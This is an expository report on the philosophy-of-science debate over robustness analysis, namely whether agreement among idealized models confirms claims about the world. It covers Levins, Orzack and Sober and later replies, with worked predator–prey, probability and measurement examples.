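# Can agreement among idealized models confirm claims about the world? Orzack and Sober's objection and the replies

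## Idealized models and results that hold in several of them

In robustness analysis, a scientist builds several models of the same thing, each with different simplifications, and looks for results that all of them yield. Many scientists trust such a result more than one that only a single model yields. The ecologist Richard Levins gave the practice its best-known defence in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Orzack and Sober challenged the step from agreement among models to truth about the world in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), and philosophers of science have argued about the practice ever since. In reply, Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005) defended a conditional claim about the causal structure that the models share.

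### Models and their false assumptions

In this report, a model is a description, often a set of equations, that stands in for some part of the world, called its target system. Examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* include the Bohr model of the atom, a scale model of a bridge and a model of predators and their prey. Models are simpler than their targets, and much of the simplicity comes from idealizations, which are assumptions that the modeller knows to be false of the target but makes to keep the model workable. For example, a physicist may assume that a plane is frictionless, and an economist may assume that buyers know everything.

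Such assumptions do little harm when the model is based on a good theory. A physicist who treats the string of a pendulum as weightless can use mechanics to calculate how far a real pendulum will depart from the ideal one. Weisberg points out that Newtonian mechanics is so well developed that models derived from it have guided satellites to other planets. Population biologists have no comparable general theory they can use to calculate the error when they leave out the age of the animals or the delay between feeding and reproduction.

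Suppose an ecologist's model yields some result R. The model's core, C, consists of the assumptions shared by a whole family of models, usually the causal structure that interests the ecologist. Its auxiliaries, A1, A2 and so on, are the assumptions that vary, or could vary, between models in the family. If an auxiliary is false, the ecologist would like to know whether R depends on it. To find out, the ecologist can replace it with a different auxiliary and see whether the model still yields R. Deleting the auxiliary seldom works, because the equations need something in its place to yield any result. Comparing the model with data may not settle the matter either, because errors can cancel to produce a good fit, and the false auxiliary alone can produce a bad one.

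### Levins's proposal

Levins was concerned with how to study evolution and changes in population size together. Population geneticists followed the genes of one species at a time and usually took the environment to be constant. Population ecologists let the environment vary and dealt with several species together, but they treated each species as genetically uniform and so ignored evolution. Evidence was growing that the two processes happen on comparable timescales, so biologists had to study both at once. A faithful model might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations with time lags, and some of the parameters would each take a lifetime to measure. Nobody could solve the equations, and even if someone did, the solution would be too complicated to mean anything to a human reader.

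The faithful model had some basis in the ecology of the period. According to Hasnes-Beninson (2024), in *A strategy to what end*, ecologists in the dominant programme first catalogued every factor behind a phenomenon, then measured the effect of each on population density, and only then looked for mathematical rules. Hasnes-Beninson reads the 1966 paper as an outline of method for a rival programme, and denies that Levins meant it as a general theory of modelling. That may be why Levins gave so little argument for the sentence that made the paper famous.

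Levins held that no manageable model could be as general, realistic and precise as one would like all at once. He preferred to give up precision and use curves specified only as rising or falling. Such models still make artificial assumptions, and he used a map to explain the difficulty this creates. Everyone knows that distances on a map correspond to distances on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that a microscope would show only the fibres of the paper. With a mathematical model, it is much harder to know which details represent the world and which come only from the artificial assumptions.

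His remedy was to treat the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models lead to similar results, those results depend relatively little on the details of any one model. He wrote, "Hence our truth is the intersection of independent lies." His main example was the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. He derived it from a model with two distinct habitats, another with a continuous range of environments, and a third that added a simple genetic system.

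Levins also gave an example of a result that fails. A standard equation for limited population growth implies that species which multiply faster have smaller populations on average, and a quite different model with many predators and prey implies the same. Levins refused to accept this as a biological fact because he traced both derivations to an unintended feature of the equations, in which a high rate of increase also speeds up the crash when a population has grown too large. Adding some outside predation to the simple equation can reverse the result. Agreement between two models was therefore never enough for him, since it also mattered what the models had in common.

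The logic became explicit in Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*. With A for the auxiliaries, it runs:

C and A1 together imply R.
C and A2 together imply R.
Therefore C, together with (A1 or A2), implies R.

If the list of auxiliaries covers every admissible alternative, C implies R by itself. Lists in real science rarely do, and for those cases Levins claimed only that a more inclusive list allows more confidence that C implies R. He called R a "robust theorem". Later writers use that phrase for a conditional statement that includes C, so "robust result" is a better term for a result that follows from every model in a set.

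### Predators, prey and a poison

The standard example in the debate began with fish. Fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and the catch statistics showed the balance shifting towards predatory fish. When fishing recovered after the war, the balance moved back towards their prey. As Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, recounts, the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra set out to explain the shift with a pair of equations. Alfred Lotka had already treated the case of two species, as Volterra (1928), in *Variations and Fluctuations of the Number of Individuals in Animal Species*, acknowledged in a footnote, and the model now carries both names:

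dV/dt = rV − aVP
dP/dt = abVP − mP

Here V is the number of prey, P is the number of predators, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those numbers change. Without predators, prey multiply at rate r. Each predator catches prey at rate aV, so it catches twice as many when prey are twice as common. Each catch yields b new predators, and predators die at rate m.

Suppose that r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and m = 0.5, in arbitrary units. Both populations hold steady when their rates of change are zero. Predators die at a rate of 0.5 and produce half a birth per catch, so each predator must make one catch per unit of time to keep their population steady. This happens when V = 10. The prey population holds steady when predators remove prey as fast as the prey multiply, which happens when P = 10.

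From any other starting point the two populations rise and fall in an endless cycle, but their averages over a cycle are the same two numbers. The predator population grows at a rate of abV − m per head. Over a full cycle it returns to where it began, so this growth rate must average zero, and V must average m/(ab), which is 10. The same reasoning applied to the prey shows that P also averages 10.

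If a poison kills both species at an extra rate of 0.2, predators die at a rate of 0.7, so each needs 1.4 catches per unit of time, which requires a prey population of 14. The prey's own growth rate drops to 0.8, which 8 predators cancel. This illustrates the Volterra principle, that killing both species at a higher rate raises the number of prey and lowers the number of predators. Fishing works like the poison, and Volterra used this to explain the Adriatic catches.

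One assumption behind the calculation is plainly false. Prey without predators would multiply for ever. A more sensible equation gives the habitat a carrying capacity K, the largest number of prey that it can support:

dV/dt = rV(1 − V/K) − aVP

Let K = 50. The predator equation has not changed, so the prey still balance at 10 without the poison and at 14 with it. At V = 10, the prey grow by 0.8 per head, which supports 8 predators. With the poison, growth per head is 1 − 14/50 − 0.2 = 0.52, and the predators fall to 5.2.

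| Model | Predators, before and after poison | Prey, before and after poison |
|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra | 10 → 8 | 10 → 14 |
| With carrying capacity | 8 → 5.2 | 10 → 14 |

The numbers of predators differ between the models, but the direction of change is the same. It is also the same if the poison is represented as a cut in r, as Weisberg does, which would leave 5.76 predators instead of 5.2. The endless cycles, however, disappear when growth is limited. With K = 50, each swing close to the balance point is only a little over a third as large as the one before, and the populations settle down. They settle more slowly with a larger K, but they settle with any finite K. An ecologist who had only the Lotka–Volterra model would have had both results, the principle and the cycles, with no hint that the cycles depend on unlimited growth.

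For this auxiliary assumption, the ecologist can prove the result generally instead of comparing cases. Let g(V) be the prey's growth rate per head, given by any formula in which crowding never increases it. With a poison that kills at rate d, the balance point is V = (m + d)/(ab) and P = (g(V) − d)/a. A larger d means more prey, which cannot raise g(V), so there must be fewer predators. The argument covers both rows of the table and every other growth law of this kind, provided some predators survive. In the carrying-capacity model, none survive at doses above about 0.57, and any further increase in poison only reduces the prey.

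Both models still make the idealized assumption that a predator's catch rises in proportion to the number of prey, however full the predator is. Weisberg discusses a further model in which the catch levels off, and there too the poison raises the number of prey relative to predators. Räz proved the principle for a general class of models in which neither the growth of the prey nor the predators' catch has a fixed formula. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, also found it in simulations that follow individual animals. They distinguish between robustness to new parameter values (K = 60 instead of 50, say), to new causal assumptions (such as a carrying capacity), and to a new mathematical framework (such as their simulations).

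### Following from the models and being true

Whether a result R follows from a set of models is a different question from whether R is true of the world. Algebra or a computer can answer the first question, and for the Volterra principle the answer is yes across a wide range of models. Answering the second takes something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two separate stages of inquiry, in which scientists learn about a model by building and manipulating it and then have to translate what they have learned into knowledge of the target system. Levins's 1966 wording does not separate these stages. He describes a result as "relatively free of the details of the model", which is a mathematical claim, and also calls it "our truth", which seems to be a claim about animals.

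Boyce, Carpentier and Linnell (2025), in *Coexisting with large carnivores based on the Volterra principle*, found relatively few field demonstrations or experiments that directly support the principle, although it is nearly a century old. In one supporting case, cottony cushion scale insects became more common and ladybird beetles became rarer when DDT was used after the Second World War. In another, elk have increased in Alberta, where people hunt both elk and wolves, since the wolves recovered more than thirty years ago. The elk are weaker evidence because their numbers depend on much besides wolves and hunters. Boyce and colleagues also describe systems where one should not expect the principle to hold, such as Canadian lynx and snowshoe hares, because the hares' food plants affect the dynamics and the lynx disperse over vast areas.

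Evidence of this kind supports a claim to some degree, but the word "confirm" has two meanings that are easy to confuse, which Maher (2005) distinguishes in *Confirmation Theory*. Pr(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H, and Pr(H | E) is its probability given evidence E. Evidence confirms a hypothesis incrementally if it raises the hypothesis's probability even slightly, so that Pr(H | E) > Pr(H). It confirms the hypothesis absolutely if Pr(H | E) is high, above some threshold of at least one half.

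A medical test shows the difference, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) has an example of this sort without figures. Suppose that one person in a hundred has a disease, and that a test comes out positive for 90 per cent of people who have it and 10 per cent of people who do not. Let H be the hypothesis that a patient has the disease, and E a positive result. Bayes's theorem gives:

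Pr(E) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.108
Pr(H | E) = (0.9 × 0.01) / 0.108 ≈ 0.083

The positive result makes the disease about eight times as probable, but the patient is still very probably healthy. H therefore has incremental confirmation without absolute confirmation. The probability of the opposite hypothesis, that the patient is healthy, drops from 0.99 to about 0.92, so that hypothesis has absolute confirmation even though the evidence counts against it. The probabilities change because a positive result is nine times as likely for a sick patient as for a healthy one. If it were equally likely for both, it would not be evidence for either hypothesis.

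A defender of robustness analysis only has to show that agreement among idealized models raises the probability of R somewhat, even if R remains improbable. Orzack and Sober dispute even this weaker claim.

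## Orzack and Sober's argument that agreement is uninformative or redundant

Levins wrote that a result that does not hold across models "cannot be asserted as a biological fact". Orzack and Sober inferred from this that he took agreement among models to be evidence for a biological claim, of a different kind from observation. Weisberg reports that they understood Levins to be proposing a way to confirm claims about nature without examining it, and that they argued it could not work.

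Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010), in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, report their argument, as Weisberg does, as a division into three cases according to what the modeller knows. With its steps made explicit, it runs:

1. Each of the models M1, …, Mn entails R.
2. The modeller knows that at least one of the models is true, or knows that all of them are false, or does not know whether any of them is true.
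3. If the modeller knows that at least one model is true, R must be true, but R then owes its support to whatever shows that one of the models is true.
4. If the modeller knows that all the models are false, their agreement is no evidence for R.
5. If the modeller does not know whether any of the models is true, their agreement is again no evidence for R.
6. Therefore agreement among models never adds to the evidence for R.

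Premise 4 relies on the fact that a false premise can validly lead to either true or false conclusions. Suppose we start from the false premise that whales are fish. If we add that all fish live in water, it follows that whales live in water, which is true. If we instead add that all fish have gills, it follows that whales have gills, which is false. Someone who knows only that R follows from a false model therefore cannot tell whether R is true.

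Weisberg extends the argument on the critics' behalf, concluding that robustness analysis would work only when scientists don't need it. If they knew that all their models were true, they would have no need to compare them. They compare models because all of them contain idealizations and are therefore false, but according to the argument, agreement among false models is worthless.

Premise 3 is right about the source of R's support but understates the role of agreement. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has one of three infections, cannot tell which, and finds that the same antibiotic cures all three. The case for the antibiotic depends both on the laboratory results that narrowed the diagnosis to three and on the agreement, that is, the fact that the same drug works for all three. The agreement would be redundant only if the doctor already knew which infection the patient had, since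 otherwise the doctor would have to order more tests without it.

### The least probable that R can be

One inequality covers all three cases:

Pr(R) ≥ Pr(at least one of M1, …, Mn is true)

The inequality holds because R is true whenever one of the models is true, so R is at least as probable as the claim that one of them is true. If the modeller knows that one of the models is true, the right-hand side is 1 and R is certain. If the modeller knows that they are all false, the right-hand side is 0, and the inequality doesn't constrain the probability of R, since no probability is below 0. If the modeller doesn't know, the right-hand side is usually between 0 and 1.

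Suppose that three models have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and that at most one of them can be true. The probability that one of them is true is the sum, 0.35, so R has a probability of at least 0.35. The other 0.65 belongs to the possibility that all three are false:

Pr(R) = 0.35 + 0.65 × Pr(R | none of the three is true)

A modeller who thinks R has an even chance if all three models are false will give R a probability of 0.675. The probability will be 0.35 if the modeller thinks R is impossible in that case, and 1 if the modeller thinks it is certain. The three proofs are compatible with all of these probabilities.

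The probabilities add up only because the models exclude one another, and many models do not. Orzack and Sober pointed out elsewhere in their critique that the growth equation dN/dt = rN is a special case of dN/dt = rN + αN², with α set to zero. If the model with probability 0.05 were a special case of the one with probability 0.2, it would add nothing, and the lower limit would be 0.3. A long list of agreeing models may therefore raise the lower limit no further than the two or three general models that include the rest.

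Orzack and Sober also considered models that are tested against data. Suppose that two competing models both fit the data reasonably well and both entail R. If the data had been different, biologists would have doubted the models. If they would still have believed R, then the data did not test R and do not support it. Orzack and Sober concluded that the plausibility of R "depends on the data and not on the fact that R is robust". They held that a prediction is testable only if some of the models under test do not entail it.

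Kuorikoski and colleagues reply that when the data cannot separate two models, the data can test only what the models share, including R. The three-model example suggests that each side is right about a different kind of data. Data that favour the second model over the first might only redistribute probability within the set, to 0.05, 0.25 and 0.05. The total is still 0.35, so the lower limit on R's probability does not change. Data that favour all three models over rivals outside the set might raise the total, and with it the limit, to 0.6.

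Lehtinen, a defender of robustness analysis, agrees with Orzack and Sober in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that robustness does not strengthen the direct evidence for a model's result, R. If R makes an observation E more likely, it does so to the same degree however many models yield R. For example, the increase in scale insects after farmers used DDT is equally good direct evidence for the Volterra principle whether one model implies the principle or twenty do. If agreement among models helps confirm R, it must do so in some other way.

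### When every model shares the mistake

For the case in which the models are known to be false, Orzack and Sober gave the example of models in which natural selection is the only force acting on a population. Chance also changes gene frequencies in a finite population, so these models assume an infinite one. They therefore all agree that the population is infinite, although every real population is finite.

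Kuorikoski and colleagues think this is a poor counterexample. Nobody builds such a model to find out how large a population is, and selection could not make a population infinite. The modellers assumed an infinite population for mathematical reasons, and the result only restates that assumption. Kuorikoski and colleagues take robustness analysis to concern results that the mechanism in the model could bring about.

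That reply does not help with a thrown ball. In one family of models, someone throws a ball into the air and it comes back down to launch height. The models differ in the strength of gravity and the launch angle, but they all omit air drag. Without drag, the ball regains on the way down all the energy of motion it lost on the way up, so in every model it returns to launch height at its launch speed. At 30 metres per second under ordinary gravity, the flight lasts 3.1 seconds at a launch angle of 30 degrees and 5.3 seconds at 60 degrees. Halving gravity in the 60-degree model doubles the time to 10.6 seconds. The return speed is 30 metres per second in all three models, and adding more models that vary only gravity and launch angle would not change it.

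Real balls come back slower, because air takes energy from them in both directions. If drag grows with the square of speed, a ball thrown straight up at speed v returns at

v / √(1 + v²/u²)

where u is its terminal speed, the steady speed it would reach in a long fall. For a baseball u is roughly 40 metres per second, so a ball thrown up at 30 returns at 24. The return speed is exactly the kind of result that a modeller might want to know, and the mechanism in the models does produce it. The agreement is perfect and the result is wrong by a quarter.

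Air drag is easy to spot because everyone knows about it. A defender of robustness analysis will correctly say that the modeller varied the wrong things and should have tried a model with drag. But this advice works only for assumptions that somebody has thought of changing and knows how to change. The assumption of no drag is an undischarged idealization, a false assumption that no model in the set has replaced. Ecologists may have several in their models without knowing which matter. Orzack and Sober asked readers to consider that robustness may reflect "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world".

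They also objected to the word "independent" in Levins's phrase about independent lies. Schupbach reports in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* that they considered two meanings and rejected both. In the first, two claims are logically independent if either could be true or false whether or not the other is true. Models with contrary simplifications fail this test. If one model assumes that animals mate at random and another that like mates with like, the two assumptions can't both be true. In the second, models are independent if knowing the result of one gives the modeller no information about the result of the next. Levins rules this out by asking for models that share a biological assumption. If that assumption produces R in the first model, it will probably produce R in the second as well, so the second result is less surprising than it looks. Later writers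 have proposed weaker, probabilistic kinds of independence that models might satisfy.

Levins wanted the models to share a core and wanted that core to produce their agreement. If the core is true, agreement that it produces supports the result. But the models would agree just as well if they also shared a false auxiliary assumption and that assumption produced the agreement. The modeller can't distinguish these cases from the agreement alone and needs some other way to do so.

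### Does a model have to be true?

The three cases sort models into true and false, but almost no scientific model is true in every detail. Kuorikoski and colleagues conclude that if a single idealization makes a model false, only the case in which all the models are false matters. Requiring truth in every detail may be too strict, since a model may only need to be good enough for the question it is used to answer.

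The ball models show that whether omitting drag matters depends on the question. A shot, the metal ball that athletes put, has a terminal speed of about 150 metres per second. If someone threw one straight up at 14 metres per second, it would return at 13.9, within half a per cent of its launch speed. Omitting drag is as false for the shot as for the baseball, but for the shot it does no harm for most purposes.

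Levins gives similar examples from biology. Under the equation dN/dt = rN, a population grows forever, so the equation is very unrealistic as a general account of growth. Bacteriologists still use it to tell species apart, by applying it only to the phase in which a culture grows exponentially. Early population geneticists assumed that the strength of selection never changes. That assumption was realistic enough for studying whether weak selection could change a population at all, but not for studying whether a varying environment could reduce genetic variety. Levins concludes that nobody can rank models by realism without knowing their purpose.

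So one might rewrite the inequality with "adequate" in place of "true":

Pr(R) ≥ Pr(at least one of the models is adequate for deciding whether R)

More models can pass this test, so the right-hand side can be much larger. But if "adequate" only means that the model gives the right answer about R, then calling a model that yields R adequate is just asserting R. The right-hand side becomes the probability of R, and the inequality is true but useless. For the inequality to be useful, we need independent grounds for judging a model adequate. For the shot, these come from mechanics, which supplies the formula for the effect of drag. For a predator–prey model, they might come from success with similar species.

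Harris (2021), in *The epistemic value of independent lies*, leaves room for this defence but argues that modellers cannot take it for granted. A modeller may have good reasons to think that several models are adequate for the purpose despite their false or incompatible assumptions, and the truth of R would then help to explain why they agree on it. Without such reasons, Harris argues, agreement on R among models with different false assumptions would be a remarkable coincidence even if R were true, so the truth of R does not explain the agreement.

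Replacing "true" with the weaker "adequate" therefore fixes the second premise without refuting the conclusion. A false model can now support R, but only if observation or a well-tested theory provides evidence that the model is adequate. Orzack and Sober gave much the same account of where support for R comes from.

### One more live candidate

The fifth premise is harder to defend. It puts a modeller who does not know whether any of the models is true in the same position as one who knows that they are all false, but the inequality gives quite different results for the two. For the modeller who does not know, a proof of R in the first model alone sets the lower limit at 0.2. A proof in the second raises it to 0.3, and a proof in the third raises it to 0.35.

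A higher lower limit does not by itself mean that R has become more probable, since the modeller may have expected the proofs all along. Suppose that the modeller has derived R from the first two models and has yet to work through the third. The modeller thinks it an even bet that R is true if the third model is, and likewise if all three are false. Then

Pr(R) = 0.2 + 0.1 + (0.05 × 0.5) + (0.65 × 0.5) = 0.65

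If the third model entails R, the first 0.5 becomes 1 and the total rises to 0.675. If it entails that R is false, the total falls to 0.625. Either result was possible before the derivation, and the modeller's confidence would have risen or fallen accordingly, as it normally does in response to evidence.

In general, when nothing else changes, a new derivation raises the probability of R by

Pr(M) × (1 − Pr(R | M))

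where M is the new model and both probabilities are those from before the derivation. The gain is small if M is improbable, and small if the modeller was already nearly sure that M would yield R. Had the modeller put the chance at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the third proof would have added only 0.005. If M contains an assumption that the modeller knows to be false, Pr(M) is zero and this route adds nothing.

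So the premise is wrong whenever at least one more model might be true and nobody has yet worked out what it implies. A doctor with a list of possible diagnoses is often in that position. The ecologists and economists in this debate rarely are, because they know that all their models contain idealizations. The correction matters more to the logic of the argument than to the practice Levins was defending.

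It also assumes that finding a proof can properly change a probability. Standard probability theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows everything that each claim entails. Such a reasoner would have started at 0.675, and the proof would not have changed that probability. Lehtinen reports that in 2025 McLoone, Orzack and Sober made this point the centre of a restated objection.

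The calculation kept the probability of R at one half for the case in which all three models are false, and that case has a probability of 0.65. If agreement among the three were a reason to raise that one half, it would matter far more than another increase of 0.025. In his reply, Levins in effect tries to give such a reason.

### What Levins and Plutynski each concede

Levins replied in the same issue of the journal. He wrote that the analysis into three cases "is not relevant to the problem of robustness that was posed". He argued that a useful model has to be both like and unlike its target, so some parts of it may be true while others are false or hold only in special cases. The problem is to find out what the true part implies. He thought Orzack and Sober could not even state that problem, because formal analysis classifies a partly true model as false and goes no further.

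His alternative changes the inequality. Suppose an ecologist gives a probability of 0.8 to the core C and, because every complete model contains some known falsehood, a probability of zero to each of the models. By the original inequality, agreement among the models guarantees nothing. But if the auxiliaries in the set cover every admissible alternative, C entails R by itself, and then

Pr(R) ≥ Pr(C) = 0.8

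A set of models that are all false has now yielded a high lower limit on the probability of R. The limit holds only if the ecologist has grounds for giving the core a probability of 0.8 and the auxiliaries include whatever is actually the case. Levins thought that if the list of auxiliaries is incomplete but the ecologist feels that it spans a wide enough range, it is reasonable to generalize and claim that C usually implies R, which is "not very exciting as a mathematical theorem but may be good biology". That step is a judgement about alternatives that nobody has tried. The ball models would go wrong at the same step, since any number of gravities and launch angles might feel like a wide range.

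Levins denied that he had proposed a way to reach the truth without observation. He wrote that observation enters when the scientist chooses the core and plausible auxiliaries, and again when someone tests the core's predictions. Naturalists have watched predators eat prey for a very long time, so the predator–prey case has plenty of the first kind of observation, but Boyce and colleagues found that tests of the predictions are scarce.

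Levins concedes a good deal to Orzack and Sober in this answer. In his conclusions, he claims strong support for the shared result, R, only "if we also have confidence that the constant part is true", meaning the core, C. Agreement among the models does not justify that confidence, so the support for R comes from whatever supports C. Orzack and Sober had made the same claim about whole models. Levins still denies that agreement is redundant, because a biologist may be sure of C without knowing that it leads to R. When a general proof is out of reach, comparing several models with the same core is a way to find out. Weisberg sympathizes with Levins but finds his reply vague about how such agreement confirms a prediction. He accepts that the 1993 argument is valid for arbitrary sets of models but doubts that it applies to the sets that scientists build.

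Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, looks for a middle ground between the two sides. She agrees with the critics that Levins would be wrong if he made the choice between models a matter of taste, but she doubts that he did. She also thinks both sides could accept the ideal of improving a model's fit to the world by adding variables and removing false assumptions. With complex systems, scientists often cannot do this, but they can answer limited questions under simplifying assumptions and combine the results.

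Her main example is a short derivation by the geneticist Motoo Kimura about neutral mutations, which neither help nor harm their carriers. A population of N animals, each with two copies of a gene, has 2N copies in all. If each copy mutates at rate u, then 2Nu new mutations appear in each generation. A new neutral mutation has a chance of 1/(2N) of eventually spreading to the whole population. The rate K at which neutral mutations replace one another is therefore

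K = 2Nu × 1/(2N) = u

and the size of the population cancels out. If u is one in a million, a population of a thousand produces a new mutation only once in 500 generations, but each has a chance of one in 2,000. A population of a million produces two in every generation, each with a chance of one in two million. The rate of replacement is one in a million either way.

The assumptions of the neutral model are almost never strictly true. Mutations have to be perfectly neutral, for example, and changes at one site in a gene must not affect changes at another. Geneticists still use the model as a baseline. In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman compared a gene in closely related species of fruit fly, counting the mutations that alter the protein and those that do not. If all the mutations were neutral, the ratio of protein-altering mutations to the others should be the same for differences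 between species as for variation within them. The proportion of protein-altering changes was higher between species than within them, and McDonald and Kreitman concluded that natural selection had favoured some of these changes. In Plutynski's terms, the model's false assumptions can be "discharged" here because they are harmless to the hypothesis under test.

Orzack and Sober replied to Plutynski in correspondence that nobody disputes such uses of models. They said these uses belong to the discovery of hypotheses, while their 1993 critique was about justifying hypotheses. Plutynski answers that the line is hard to draw in practice, since the same derivation may first show what is possible and later help researchers decide what counts as a fair test. The fruit-fly case supports her on that point, but it gives weaker support to robustness analysis, because a single model supplied the baseline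 and the confirmation came from the genetic data. The only agreement in the case is that Kimura's result holds for every population size.

Plutynski makes modest claims for robust theorems. She writes that scientists would not "stake their careers on" one, but that if they can discharge the assumptions of the different models, they can call the theorem indirectly or partially confirmed. She ends her paper by suggesting that robustness analysis provides "if not confirmation, then something near enough". Anything that raises the probability of a claim confirms it incrementally, so "near enough" would have to mean either a small rise or none, and Plutynski does not say which.

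## Agreement among measurements and agreement among models

When two laboratories measure a quantity by different methods and get the same answer, almost everyone becomes more confident in it, including people who doubt Levins. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warns that several kinds of agreement are called robustness, and that an argument for one kind may not work for another. A result has measurement robustness if different measurements or experiments on the world yield it, and derivational robustness if it follows from different sets of model assumptions. According to Kuorikoski and colleagues, Woodward holds that derivational robustness gives no extra reason to believe a result.

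### Thirteen routes to one number

The usual example of measurement robustness is Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen gas. In the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin argued that atoms exist by comparing thirteen ways of measuring it. His values ran from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³.

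One route used the jiggling of tiny grains suspended in a liquid, called Brownian motion. Albert Einstein had calculated how far a grain should drift if molecules are knocking it around. The fewer molecules in the standard amount, the further the grain drifts. With the modern value for that number of molecules, a grain half a micrometre in radius drifts about 5 micrometres along a given line in 30 seconds in water at room temperature. If the number were a quarter as large, the grain would drift about 10 micrometres. Another route used radium, which gives off particles that turn into helium atoms. Physicists can count the particles, measure the volume of helium they produce, and work out how many atoms are in a standard volume of the gas.

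A mistake about the viscosity of water would spoil the calculation from the grains but not the one from helium. If matter were not made of atoms, there would be no obvious reason for the two to give similar numbers. The philosopher Wesley Salmon said that such agreement would then be "miraculous".

Some of Perrin's routes, however, were more independent than others. Four of them used Brownian motion, and all four gave values 8 to 15 per cent too high, so they may have shared an error. The helium measurements did not involve the grains, so they supported the grain results more than another grain experiment would have.

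### Errors that methods share

The philosopher William Wimsatt gave the standard calculation in a 1981 essay, which Soler, Trizio and colleagues (2012) reprinted in *Characterizing the Robustness of Science*. He began with a long chain of reasoning, in which every step has to be right. If each of ten steps has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, the whole chain has only a 60 per cent chance of being sound. With several separate arguments for the same conclusion, one good argument is enough. If n methods each mislead with probability p, and do so independently, they all mislead with probability

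pⁿ

If five independent methods each have a 0.2 probability of reporting R when R is false, the probability that all five do so is 0.00032.

Now suppose that the methods have a questionable assumption in common. If R is false, there is a probability q that this assumption makes every method report R anyway. If it does not, the methods err independently as before. The probability that all of them are wrong is then

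q + (1 − q)pⁿ

Suppose also that R starts with a probability of 0.5 and that every method reports R if R is true. By Bayes's theorem, once all the methods have reported R, its probability is 1/(1 + e), where e is the probability of joint error.

| Agreeing methods | Joint error, q = 0 | Probability of R | Joint error, q = 0.05 | Probability of R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.833 | 0.24 | 0.806 |
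| 2 | 0.04 | 0.962 | 0.088 | 0.919 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.992 | 0.058 | 0.946 |
| 5 | 0.00032 | 0.9997 | 0.0503 | 0.952 |
| No limit | 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.952 |

With a 5 per cent chance of a shared error, almost all the benefit comes from the first three methods. A sixth method of the same kind would raise the probability of R by only about 0.0002. A sixth method that did not rely on the questionable assumption would raise it from 0.952 to 0.990, even if it were otherwise no more reliable. This is why the helium measurements were so useful to Perrin.

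The thrown-ball models that omit air drag are an extreme case. They would agree on the return speed however slowly real balls came back, so q is 1, and the probability of R stays at 0.5 no matter how many models there are.

The formula also treats R as a yes-or-no question, which understates the strength of Perrin's evidence. Two faulty measurements of Avogadro's number could easily give different wrong answers, so an accidental match is unlikely. A predator-prey model often predicts only whether a population will rise or fall, so any two models that get the direction wrong will agree.

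Wimsatt knew that independence was the weak point, and he took an example from the debate among biologists of his time over group selection, the idea that evolution works partly through the success or failure of whole groups. In 1978 Michael Wade reviewed twelve mathematical models, almost all of which implied that group selection would rarely matter. In Wade's experiments with flour beetles, however, it was strong enough to overwhelm opposing selection among individuals. Wade found five unrealistic assumptions in the models, each of which worked against group selection. Every model contained at least three of them, and five models contained all five. One was that groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups, although differences in reproduction affect selection far more.

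Some of the modellers were sympathetic to group selection, so a shared opinion does not explain why their models agreed. Wimsatt blamed a shared habit of treating a group as a mere collection of individuals. He called this kind of agreement "pseudorobustness".

### Three definitions of independence

In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Schupbach considers several definitions of independence and argues that models with a common core satisfy none of them. Let R1 mean that the first model yields R, and R2 that the second does.

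Unconditional independence means that R1 does not change the probability of R2:

Pr(R1 & R2) = Pr(R1) × Pr(R2)

As Orzack and Sober pointed out, models with a common core fail this test, but good measurements fail it too. In the table's example with q = 0, each method initially has a 0.6 probability of reporting R. Once one method has reported R, the probability that the next will also report it rises to 0.87. When two reliable instruments measure the same thing, one's reading should help predict the other's, so failing this test is not a defect.

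Reliability independence means that whether one method misleads does not change the probability that another does. Wimsatt's formula assumes it, and Kuorikoski and colleagues adopt it for models. Schupbach's counterexample is a pair of predator–prey models that differ only in whether prey are caught at a rate proportional to the number of predators. Both assume that prey cannot hide or learn, so if that assumption makes one model misleading, it probably makes the other misleading too. In the example with q = 0.05, if R is false, the second method has a 0.24 probability of misleading, which rises to 0.37 if the first has misled.

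Schupbach takes the notion of confirmational independence from the philosopher Branden Fitelson. Two results, R1 and R2, are confirmationally independent regarding a hypothesis H if R1 supports H to the same degree whether or not the scientist already knows R2. Suppose that the Volterra principle is false, and that models yield it only because they assume that prey breed at a constant rate. Then a second model with that assumption will probably yield the principle too, so its result adds less support than the first model's did. The table shows this decline if we measure support as the factor by which each report multiplies the odds on R. When q = 0, every report multiplies the odds by 5, but when q = 0.05, the first three reports multiply them by 4.2, 2.7 and 1.5.

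A factor of 2.7 still helps, so agreement can be useful without independence. Schupbach denies that even partial independence captures what scientists mean by diverse methods, and he proposes an account based on ruling out rival explanations.

### What independence means for evidence

In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) ask what independence has to mean for observations and experiments rather than for models. Many philosophers require methods to rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. Stegenga and Menon call this ontic independence and show that it is not enough.

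Their example is a murder case in which half the suspects come from La Jolla, a district of San Diego. The detective finds a blond hair and some type A blood, both from the murderer. The tests for hair and blood share no important assumptions. Among the suspects from La Jolla, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, while both figures are 40 per cent for the other suspects. Each clue alone therefore raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 0.5 to 0.6. However, only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both features, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability from 0.5 to one third.

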